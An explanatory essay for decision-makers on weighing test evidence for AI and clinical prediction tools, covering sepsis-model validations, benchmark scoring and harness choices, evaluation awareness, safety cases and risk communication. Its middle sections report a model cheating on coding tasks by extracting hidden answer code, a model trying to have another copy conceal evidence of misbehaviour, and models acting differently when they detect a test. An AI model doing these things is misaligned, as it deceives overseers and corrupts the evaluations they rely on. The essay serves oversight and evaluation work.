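Hospitals have already had these problems with a model of sepsis risk. Sepsis is a severe and often fatal reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors recognise it early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It scored every patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

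Developers often describe a sepsis prediction model by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system.

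At the alert setting Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have needed to assess eight to find one case. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the cases where an alert could have improved on what doctors were already doing.

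The two sets of figures differed partly because they measured different things. Epic identified sepsis patients by billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

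A hospital that bought the model based on the developer's figures could hardly have found this difference from an AUC alone. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers complained that the growth of proprietary models had led to many confidential performance documents that no outside expert had reviewed.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals could adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the second version did better than the first at every site. The 2021 study therefore doesn't show that developers' figures are always inflated, and it isn't fair evidence against the current product. But more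 than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

When set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, even the better version was right in only 13% to 26% of its alarms, depending on the health system. The alert threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alarms than it expected or miss far more patients.

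The study also found a gap like the blank records in the triage case. The second version can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The researchers therefore excluded patients who had sepsis by then but no blood count, which removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A chief medical officer there could have read an accurate summary of the model's performance without realising that it left out these patients. The AUC matters less to her than whether anyone has tested the model at her own hospital, with a sensible definition of sepsis, and which patients the test excluded.

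### One model, several scores

Results for the same model and the same patients can also change with the method of evaluation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area in two ways. Counting each stay once, using its highest relevant score, gave the second Epic model an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Assessing its predictions hour by hour gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

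Many hospitals silence repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. An early false alert could silence a later correct one. The study has not yet been peer reviewed and used a version of the model that had not been adjusted to local patients, so other hospitals may get better results. Tuttle and colleagues also acknowledge that the hourly method depends on debatable choices, such as how far ahead a prediction should look. But the hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences when alerts keep appearing.

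Frontier models leave even more room for such choices. METR measures the length of the coding tasks that an AI model can complete in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. In June 2026 METR gave these tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

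METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270, both outside that interval. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. A confidence interval covers only sampling variation under one scoring rule, so an approver who saw only the first estimate and its interval would not know that another rule gave a figure over 20 times higher.

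The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the decision. A company that wants to give the model unsupervised programming work should count cheating as failure, because a program that only appears to work is useless or harmful. Someone worried about cyberattacks might be more interested in the cheating itself, since cyberattacks also involve finding and exploiting weaknesses. METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI, to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research.

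A test's set-up can matter as much as its scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI model has to work out without instructions. The model plays through a harness, the software that presents each game, passes on the model's moves and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, the best score was 99.9%, at a lower cost.

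OpenAI had noticed the same effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize now reports results for both harnesses.

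ARC Prize considers the standard harness fairer for comparing companies, while the other harness shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. Comparing scores from different harnesses is an easy mistake to make. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

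An approver should ask which test set-up is closest to the one her customers or staff will use. If she is worried about a dangerous capability, she should also ask about the strongest set-up a determined user could build, because a capable model can look harmless when tested in a poor set-up.

The definition of failure can also change which model looks safer. In the repeated-testing study mentioned earlier, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its responses, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. A hospital that needs a readable answer and a developer that fears misuse could reasonably rank the two models differently.

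### Models that behave differently under test

All the calculations so far assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A sepsis score does, because it applies the same formula to past and present patients. General-purpose models may not, because they can respond to signs that they are being tested, such as an artificial task or an empty inbox. This is called evaluation awareness. A model might behave better in tests than in use, or it might perform worse than it can, which would hide a dangerous capability.

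Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it detects a test, and it detects 90% of tests. It will then misbehave in only 0.2% of tests. The chance that 300 tests find nothing is 55%, compared with about one in 430 if the model could not detect tests. If it detects every test, running more will not reveal the misbehaviour. Kaur makes a similar point about models that adopt a single strategy whenever they infer that they are being tested. The test results are then no longer independent, because they all depend on whether the model has recognised that it is being tested.

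One partial remedy is to run the same evaluation on a model already known to have the dangerous capability. If the testers can't get that model to show the capability, their failure to find it in a new model is little evidence that the new model lacks it. But Kaur adds that this check overstates how well the evaluation works on the new model if that model hides its ability and the known one does not.

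METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these faults were so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse ones. METR would be more worried by a later model that showed far fewer faults, since training might have made it better at avoiding detection.

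This conclusion is awkward for an approver, who would normally treat a cleaner result as good news. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before deployment can't settle the matter, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. The approver can at least ask for evidence from settings that gave the model no sign it was being tested, such as monitored use by the developer's own staff. METR gives OpenAI credit for that kind of monitoring. However, METR's post needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

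### Explanations and visible reasoning

An approver who looks inside the system for answers that tests leave open faces two obstacles, which Wood and Rebera (2026) describe in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. Some systems are opaque in practice, because they have too many parts for anyone to examine before the next version replaces them. Some are opaque in principle, because nobody knows what the patterns they learned in training mean. Large language models are opaque in both ways.

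Explanation tools list the factors that seem to have influenced an output. For example, an explanation might attribute a patient's low ranking by the triage tool to her normal blood pressure. That explanation comes from a second calculation, which may not match the one that produced the ranking, even if it sounds like a reason a doctor would give. Analysts can check some of these explanations. Suppose they take 100 patients whose low rankings were attributed to normal blood pressure, enter a dangerous reading for each, and find that only 40 move up the list. For the other 60, blood pressure did not decide the ranking on its own, and a nurse who relied on the explanation would have been misled.

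Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is useful evidence, and METR had access to it when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model can write a plausible account that leaves out what produced the answer. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. METR therefore praised OpenAI for not training its model against the content of its reasoning. An approver who hears that staff "read the model's reasoning and found nothing" should ask whether the developer had trained the model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable.

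Sometimes outsiders can't read a model's reasoning at all. In the harness where Astra scored 99.9%, OpenAI's system carried Astra's reasoning from one move to the next in a form that ARC Prize could not see.

Wood and Rebera argue that people with good judgement and some knowledge of a system can use it responsibly without fully understanding it. In one of their examples, a security system flags an unarmed man as a threat, and the person reviewing the video sees that he has no weapon. She can check the system's output against the video, so she doesn't need the system to explain it. A triage nurse can do the same by looking at the patient. A loan officer has less to check against, since he can't observe whether an applicant will repay. The approver should therefore find out what people can check the output against and whether they will have time to do so. A nurse who gets 24 false alerts for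 every true one probably won't have time.

### No evidence of danger, or evidence of no danger?

A report that "testing found no evidence of danger" could mean that thorough tests came back clean, or that nobody ran a test capable of finding the danger. To tell these apart, the approver can ask how likely a clean result would have been if the system were dangerous. A tool that fails one time in 100 would pass all 300 tests in a run only 5% of the time, while one that fails one time in 10,000 would pass them all 97% of the time. A clean run is therefore good evidence that the tool doesn't fail as often as one time in 100, but almost no evidence that it never fails, since a tool that fails one time in 10,000 would pass nearly as often as a perfect one.

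The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a system is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and who judges an unsafe deployment to be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Test results with no failures must then shift the odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 tests without a failure. If the rates are one in 10,000 and half that, it takes 92,097. For rare and catastrophic failures, Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger sets of test questions and rely on other kinds of evidence.

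Testers can measure the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, and an approver can pay for more tests to reduce it. If nobody tested for a risk, there is no estimate to improve. A single overall score tends to hide this difference. The triage tool's 1% bound applies only to patients with complete records, and the risk for everyone else is unknown.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The idea goes back to a problem about counting animal species. If a naturalist has seen many of her recorded species only once, there are probably many more to find. Similarly, if the latest tests of a coding agent keep revealing new kinds of mistake, it is too early to stop testing.

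Developers are tempted to check the result after each batch of tests and stop as soon as it looks good enough. Doing so makes an ordinary confidence bound too optimistic. The bound that Li and colleagues calculate remains valid however often the developer looks, but only if the test tasks are drawn from real use, or the developer knows how they differ from it, and the developer recognises failures when they occur. The bound also limits only how often new kinds of failure will happen, not how severe they will be, so one could be far worse than any seen before.

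If good tests could have found a failure and didn't, the chief medical officer can reasonably approve the tool and monitor it. If nobody tested for the failure, she can postpone the decision until someone does, or limit the approval to what the tests covered, for example by having nurses rank by hand any patients who have no earlier records. If no feasible test would be large enough, she could start with one ward and a way to switch the tool off, which makes sense if the hospital would notice early failures and could correct them. Starting small makes much less sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the first failure might be catastrophic, so finding no evidence of danger in tests that are too small is a poor reason to release it.

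### What should the approver ask?

The six limits lead to six questions, none of which requires technical training to ask:

1. How many independent tests did the system pass, and how many failures a year could they have missed?
2. Out of every 100 alarms in real use, how many will be right, and who will check them?
3. Has anyone tested the system on our own patients or customers, and whom did they leave out?
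4. What would the score be under another reasonable scoring rule or set-up, and which is closest to how we will use it?
5. Could the system have recognised the test, and what do we know about its behaviour when it had no reason to suspect one?
6. If the system's explanation is wrong, what else could we check its output against?

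## Which documents carry technical evidence to the approver?

An approver is more likely to look for the answers to those six questions in a document than to ask an engineer in person. Technical staff write many of these documents for programmers, customers or the public, so an accurate document can still leave out information she needs for her decision.

### Model cards and system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a model card, a one- or two-page document for people who might use the model. The developer would list the intended uses, the uses to avoid, the data behind the model, the test results and any caveats. The developer would also break down the results by group, such as age or sex, because a good average can hide bad results for some people.

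A model card for the triage tool could have reported results separately for patients without earlier records. But the developer chooses which groups to report, and may not think of the one that matters at a given hospital. The card also covers only the model, and the developer doesn't know how many nurses will be on duty or how often they will overrule a ranking.

When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, which covers the model's capabilities, tests, safeguards and known risks and can run to more than a hundred pages. The card is often the fullest account a deployer can get, but it normally comes out on the day of release, after the company's own approver has decided. Developers also tend to present the results test by test, so a reader may not learn which results determined that decision or what result would have stopped the release.

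### Risk reports and risk registers

Anthropic's risk reports are closer to what an approver needs. Staff describe what the company's models can do, how that could lead to a catastrophe and which safeguards are meant to prevent it, and then judge how much risk remains. In a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic considered whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an outside organization, reviewed the report. An approver can learn from such a report how large the risk is, but she also needs to know her alternatives, such as delaying the release or limiting it to a few customers.

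Most managers already know the risk register, in which risk staff give each hazard a row listing its likelihood, severity and safeguard, the person responsible, and whether the work is finished. Registers help track unfinished work, but a row has little space for the reasoning behind a rating of "unlikely", and a reader can easily miss that several risks depend on one safeguard. At the triage hospital, half the rows might list "nurse can overrule" as the safeguard. If nurses are too busy to overrule anything on a Saturday night, all of those risks become more likely at once.

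### What a safety case contains

A safety case supplies the reasoning that a register leaves out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. As with English health software, the explanation is a structured argument, supported by evidence, about one use in one setting. The paper defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, so somebody must decide what risk is acceptable.

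Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends them for both companies' own rules and government regulation. *Safety Cases*, a paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that safety cases can help demonstrate an AI system's safety to decision-makers. Under British Ministry of Defence guidance, projects already use them to submit evidence to the authorities whose approval they need.

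The author begins with a top claim. For the triage tool, this might be that patients in this emergency department will be at least as safe with the tool as with nurses alone. The author then divides this claim into checkable sub-claims and, for each one, lists the supporting evidence and the doubts that would defeat it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| For patients with earlier records, the tool makes dangerous mistakes no more often than nurses do | 300 past patients, no dangerous mistakes | The sample is too small to show this |
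| Nurses assess patients without earlier records separately | The tool flags these patients | The flag fails when a patient has one old, irrelevant record |
| Nurses notice and correct some of the tool's mistakes | Hospital policy allows it | On busy shifts, nurses follow the ranking without looking |
| The hospital would notice if the tool got worse, and could switch it off | Monthly monitoring by analysts | The supplier updates the tool without telling anyone |

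In the argument, the author explains why the sub-claims, if true, establish the top claim. Here, the first two cover all patients, both those with earlier records and those without. The third provides a backup, so the top claim might hold even if the tool is somewhat inaccurate. If the fourth is true, the top claim stays true over time. The author should also list the assumptions, such as that the hospital won't cut the number of triage nurses.

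Writing the argument out this way exposes a weakness in the first row. Even after 300 clean tests, the tool's rate could be about twice the nurses' 0.5%, and the analysts would need about 600 clean tests to rule out a rate above the nurses'. The third row is weaker still, because a policy that lets nurses overrule the tool doesn't show that they do.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A safety case can also cover a decision made long before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company conceded that it is hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation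 or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists many of the proposed safeguards. Developers should attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments where models train, to find ways out. They should monitor the model's actions live and keep records of them that nobody can alter. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Developers should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level that blocks the run. By setting this level, they commit in advance to a result that would defeat their own claim.

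OpenAI also proposes that several senior managers review each safety case and that any one of them be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The research leaders in charge of the run should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases but hasn't published a complete one for a release, so it is too early to judge whether its approvers get a better argument than before or just a longer document. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about safety cases for frontier AI nascent and draws on safety-critical industries to rethink the foundations. Those industries have had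 mixed experience with safety cases.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe, probably after overflowing during in-flight refuelling. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

RAF Nimrod XV230 had a safety case, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his summary. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

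BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later classified the fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its own work and apologised.

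In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. He called the result a culture of "paper safety".

Haddon-Cave found twelve shortcomings in military safety cases. The most serious for AI is that their authors argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. An author who has to argue that a system is safe will naturally look for evidence in favour and try to explain away awkward results. Haddon-Cave cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly's list of traps, which includes the "apologetic" safety case, where the system doesn't quite work as intended but the author argues that this is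 fine because of some other factor. Authors write this way when a redesign would cost too much, and a developer with a finished model and a launch date is in much the same position.

Diagrams can make the problem worse. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the top claim above its sub-claims and evidence. Haddon-Cave saw diagrams that were yards long. Readers find a complex diagram impressive, but they can't judge the quality of the argument from the number of boxes.

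Haddon-Cave points out that a public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard criticisms similar to those of the Nimrod safety case. Railway operators had relied on outside consultants, and auditors had followed paper trails without asking whether the safety case was adequate. This suggests that the problems were not limited to old aircraft like the Nimrod, whose safety case came decades after its design, whereas an AI company can write one before it releases a model. There is also little proof that good safety cases prevent accidents. Another paper called *Safety Cases* sets out the research still needed to find out, including establishing what people need from a safety case and choosing suitable methods to measure whether it meets that need.

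### How to test an argument that its author wants to win

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. According to slides from the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name. Renaming would probably have achieved little on its own, and other remedies go further.

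Independent review is the most obvious remedy, although the Nimrod had an independent adviser on paper. A reviewer needs the time and access to examine the evidence, and must be able to report a bad result. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives some idea of the difficulties. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of such outside assessments as "complementing our safety cases". Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI and assess four claims:

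1. Training gave the models no incentive to undermine their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

These claims are specific enough for an outsider to refute. They also depend on one another. If the fourth is false, the third loses much of its support, because staff could have missed the attempts. An approver should therefore not judge the argument by counting how many of the four claims are confirmed.

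OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's published reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says OpenAI's chief executive had promised them the same access as employees, and complains that this arrangement gives them less.

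A second remedy is to put the counter-arguments in the document. Kelly observes that a safety case needs one person who can build the argument and another who can attack it, and that the second person is often missing. At the hospital, that person could be a triage nurse, who knows what a Saturday night there is like, just as the Nimrod's ground crews knew the state of the aircraft. The nurse could write the section on what might go wrong, and whoever wrote the safety case could reply to it but not edit it.

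The author can also be required to state in advance what would prove the claim false. Suppose the Nimrod team had written, "This aircraft is not safe if fuel can reach a hot pipe in a bay without fire suppression." An engineer could have checked that claim by examining one bay. But the claim that the Nimrod was safe seemed to gain support from every uneventful flight. This remedy takes the least effort of the three, and it helps even when nobody can find a truly independent reviewer. However, it only covers dangers that somebody has thought of, so it can't replace a critic who might think of others.

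### Who checks the analysis?

*The AQuA Book* (2025), from the British government's Government Analysis Function, gives general guidance on who should challenge an analysis. It divides the work among four roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose. The analyst designs it and carries it out. The assurer checks it and reports errors to the analyst. The approver scrutinises the work of the analyst and the assurer and confirms that the analysis was checked properly.

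The word "approver" is misleading here because this person approves the analysis, not the deployment. At the triage hospital, the commissioner is the chief medical officer, the approver might be the head of the data department, and the assurer could be an analyst from another hospital.

In a small project, one person may play several roles, but must not be both analyst and assurer. A committee can fill a role if one person, such as the chair, is accountable for it. When staff don't have time to check an analysis properly, they should say so in an assurance statement, a short account of the checks and the known limitations. They should also keep a log of assumptions that records how reliable each one is, how much it matters, who made it and who signed it off. If such a log had included the assumption that past patients with complete records are typical of all patients, it would have looked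 odd, and someone might have refused to sign it off.

The guidance also applies to AI. It recommends the same structured risk assessment for models whose workings nobody can see, but notes that transparency and suitable experts may be hard to find. The commissioning department remains accountable for the quality of work it buys from outside, so the hospital would be accountable for the quality of the supplier's tests.

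*Delivery, communication and sign-off*, a draft chapter of the guidance, adds that the approver should give the analyst evidence of the formal approval, such as the meeting notes. An analyst who reads those notes can see whether the people there understood her results, and object if they did not.

### A one-page decision paper for the hospital

The chief medical officer needs a page that sets out the choice and shows how strong the evidence is, supported by the longer documents. She doesn't need to read the whole safety case. The paper below is a made-up example for a hospital that sees 40,000 emergency patients a year.

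| Part | Text of the paper |
|---|---|
| Decision asked for | Approve an eight-week silent trial, in which the tool ranks patients but nurses don't see the rankings. Do not approve general use yet. |
| Claim | Patients will be at least as safe with the tool as with nurses alone, and most will wait less. |
| Evidence | The tool made no dangerous mistakes with 300 past patients. Its true rate could still be as high as 1%; the nurses' rate is 0.5%. The supplier reports shorter waits at two other hospitals, which nobody has checked. |
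| Not tested | Patients without earlier records, about 2,000 a year. Whether nurses correct the tool's mistakes on busy shifts. |
| Dissenting views | The senior triage nurse opposes any use at night, when she expects two nurses to follow the ranking without question. The supplier thinks the tool is ready for general use. |
| Options | (1) General use now. (2) A silent trial. (3) A live trial on weekday day shifts, with nurses ranking patients without earlier records by hand. (4) Reject the tool. We recommend 2, then 3 if the results are good. |
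| Conditions for withdrawal | In a live trial, the nurse in charge switches the tool off after eight dangerous rankings in four weeks, or at once if the supplier changes it without notice. |

An eight-week silent trial would cover about 6,000 patients, including about 300 without earlier records. If the tool makes a dangerous mistake with a fifth of those 300, reviewers should find about 60 mistakes, and no patient will have waited longer because of those mistakes.

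The limit of eight dangerous rankings is a compromise, because a lower limit would catch more bad tools but also switch off more good ones. If the live trial covers 200 patients a week, nurses working alone would make about four dangerous rankings in four weeks. A tool as safe as the nurses would still reach eight by bad luck about one time in 20, and a tool twice as dangerous would do so slightly more than half the time. The analysts can work out these chances, but the chief medical officer should choose the limit, because it depends on how she weighs a dangerous delay against the loss of a useful tool.

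She could also have received this summary:

> The tool made no dangerous errors in local testing on 300 patients. Nurses keep full control and can overrule any ranking. The supplier says two other hospitals have reported shorter waits. We have identified the main risks and put safeguards in place. We recommend approval.

A faithful summary of the same evidence would read:

> The tool made no dangerous errors with 300 past patients, but that is too few to show that it is as safe as our nurses. All 300 had complete records, and nobody has tested it on the 2,000 patients a year who have none. We don't know whether nurses will catch its mistakes on a busy shift. We recommend an eight-week silent trial before any patient depends on it.

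A fact-checker would probably pass the first summary, because each statement in it is true or at least defensible. It misleads by leaving out who was missing from the sample and by treating permission to overrule the tool as proof that nurses will. The assurer should therefore check the summary against the analysis, as well as checking the analysis itself. She can ask whether the chief medical officer would make the same decision after reading the full results. In this case, the officer would almost certainly not approve general use after reading them, despite approving it on the first summary.

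## Do senior managers understand the risk information they receive?

An accurate one-page paper still fails if the chief medical officer reads it differently from how her analysts meant it. Psychologists have studied how people read probabilities, risk charts and accounts of near misses, but mostly with students and members of the public. Research on AI comes closer to studying senior managers, though much of it records what organisations say about their own understanding. None of the researchers below gave an executive a real AI risk paper and then checked what she understood.

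### How unlikely is "very unlikely"?

Anthropic called the risk of sabotage "very low" in its pilot risk report. An approver has to turn a phrase like this into a rough number before weighing the risk against a benefit, and readers choose quite different numbers.

The best evidence on this question comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, showed sentences from the panel's reports to laypeople in 24 countries and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Some participants could consult the panel's table of definitions, while others saw the numerical range printed beside each probability phrase.

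People's estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. They interpreted "very likely" as less likely than the panel meant, and "very unlikely" as more likely. Printing the probability range beside the phrase brought their estimates closer to the panel's definitions. This pattern held across the 17 languages in the study.

Managers who read this way would overestimate a danger that their analysts call "very unlikely", and would err towards caution. For AI, the bigger problem is that the phrase covers too wide a range, even for readers who know its definition. At a hospital with 40,000 emergency patients a year, a tool that is "very unlikely" to misrank a patient dangerously could make three such mistakes a year or 3,000. Adding "under 10%" would hardly help, because both figures are below that. The chief medical officer needs the analysts' actual estimate, preferably as a number of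 patients.

This study is weak evidence about executives, because its participants read isolated sentences about the climate, had nothing at stake and couldn't ask the author questions. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes a much smaller experiment in which 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in their probability phrase. The officers interpreted most of the phrases very differently from one another, so practice in reading such reports evidently hadn't given them a shared understanding of what the phrases meant.

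### Does an honest range cost the analyst her credibility?

An analyst may leave out the range around an estimate because she fears it will make her look unsure of her work. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether readers react that way. Their five experiments involved 5,780 people in total, and one ran on the BBC News website. Participants read short, news-like texts on subjects such as immigration and climate change. Some texts gave only a figure, some added a numerical range, and some stated in words that the figure was uncertain.

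Readers who saw a range recognised that the figure was less certain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of the loss of trust. An analyst would therefore lose little trust by writing that the triage tool's rate of dangerous mistakes "could be as high as 1%", and should prefer this to "the results are subject to some uncertainty".

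The participants were members of the public reading the news. A manager who wants to launch a product may dislike a wide range because it gives her colleagues a reason to say no, a motive the participants lacked. The texts also concerned facts about the world, such as how many people had migrated, rather than the chance that a new system will fail. The researchers measured trust and did not test whether the range improved anyone's decisions.

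### How a coloured grid can rank the smaller risk higher

Many committees see risks on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Staff place each hazard in a cell, and its colour shows managers which hazards to deal with first. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such a grid can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one, even if staff fill it in correctly.

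Suppose the hospital's matrix calls a hazard "possible" if it has a 10% to 50% chance of happening in a year, and "likely" above that. Harm to between 10 and 100 patients counts as "moderate". Two hazards of the triage tool might then look like this:

| Hazard | Chance in a year | Patients delayed if it happens | Rating | Expected number of delayed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool goes offline overnight | 55% (likely) | 12 (moderate) | Red | 6.6 |
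| An update makes the tool misread blood pressure | 45% (possible) | 90 (moderate) | Amber | 40.5 |

The committee would deal with the first hazard before the second, even though the second is about six times as large. The matrix doesn't show the difference between 12 patients and 90, because both fall in the same band.

Cox also describes a case in which every hazard rated "medium" is a smaller risk than every hazard rated "low". Likelihood and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, with each scale divided in the middle, and the two scores for any hazard add up to 0.75, so the more frequent hazards are milder. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated "medium" because it is frequent, while one with 0.375 on both scales is rated "low". Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.065 for the first and 0.14 for the second, so the "low" risk is more than twice as large.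 A manager deciding which of the two is worse would do better to choose at random than to use the ratings. Real hazards won't fit this pattern exactly, but many AI systems do combine frequent small errors with a few rare and serious ones.

This result is arithmetic, so it holds whoever reads the matrix, but Cox did not measure how often matrices mislead committees in practice. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people. Matrices did not always convey the risks better than plain text did. Participants understood the matrices better when the labels made clear that each band was several times larger than the one before. The participants were not risk professionals, so a committee that sees the same matrix every month might do better. It would still need the underlying numbers to notice a reversal like the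 one in the table.

### Near misses that look like successes

Managers also judge a system by what has happened so far. A near miss is an event that could well have ended badly but, by luck, didn't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied how people judge such events. Their participants included NASA employees and contractors.

Students and NASA staff read about a project manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft who had skipped checks under time pressure. In one version, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of its chance position relative to the sun. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. The manager's decisions were identical in all three. Both groups made the mistake of rating him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and much lower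 after the failure.

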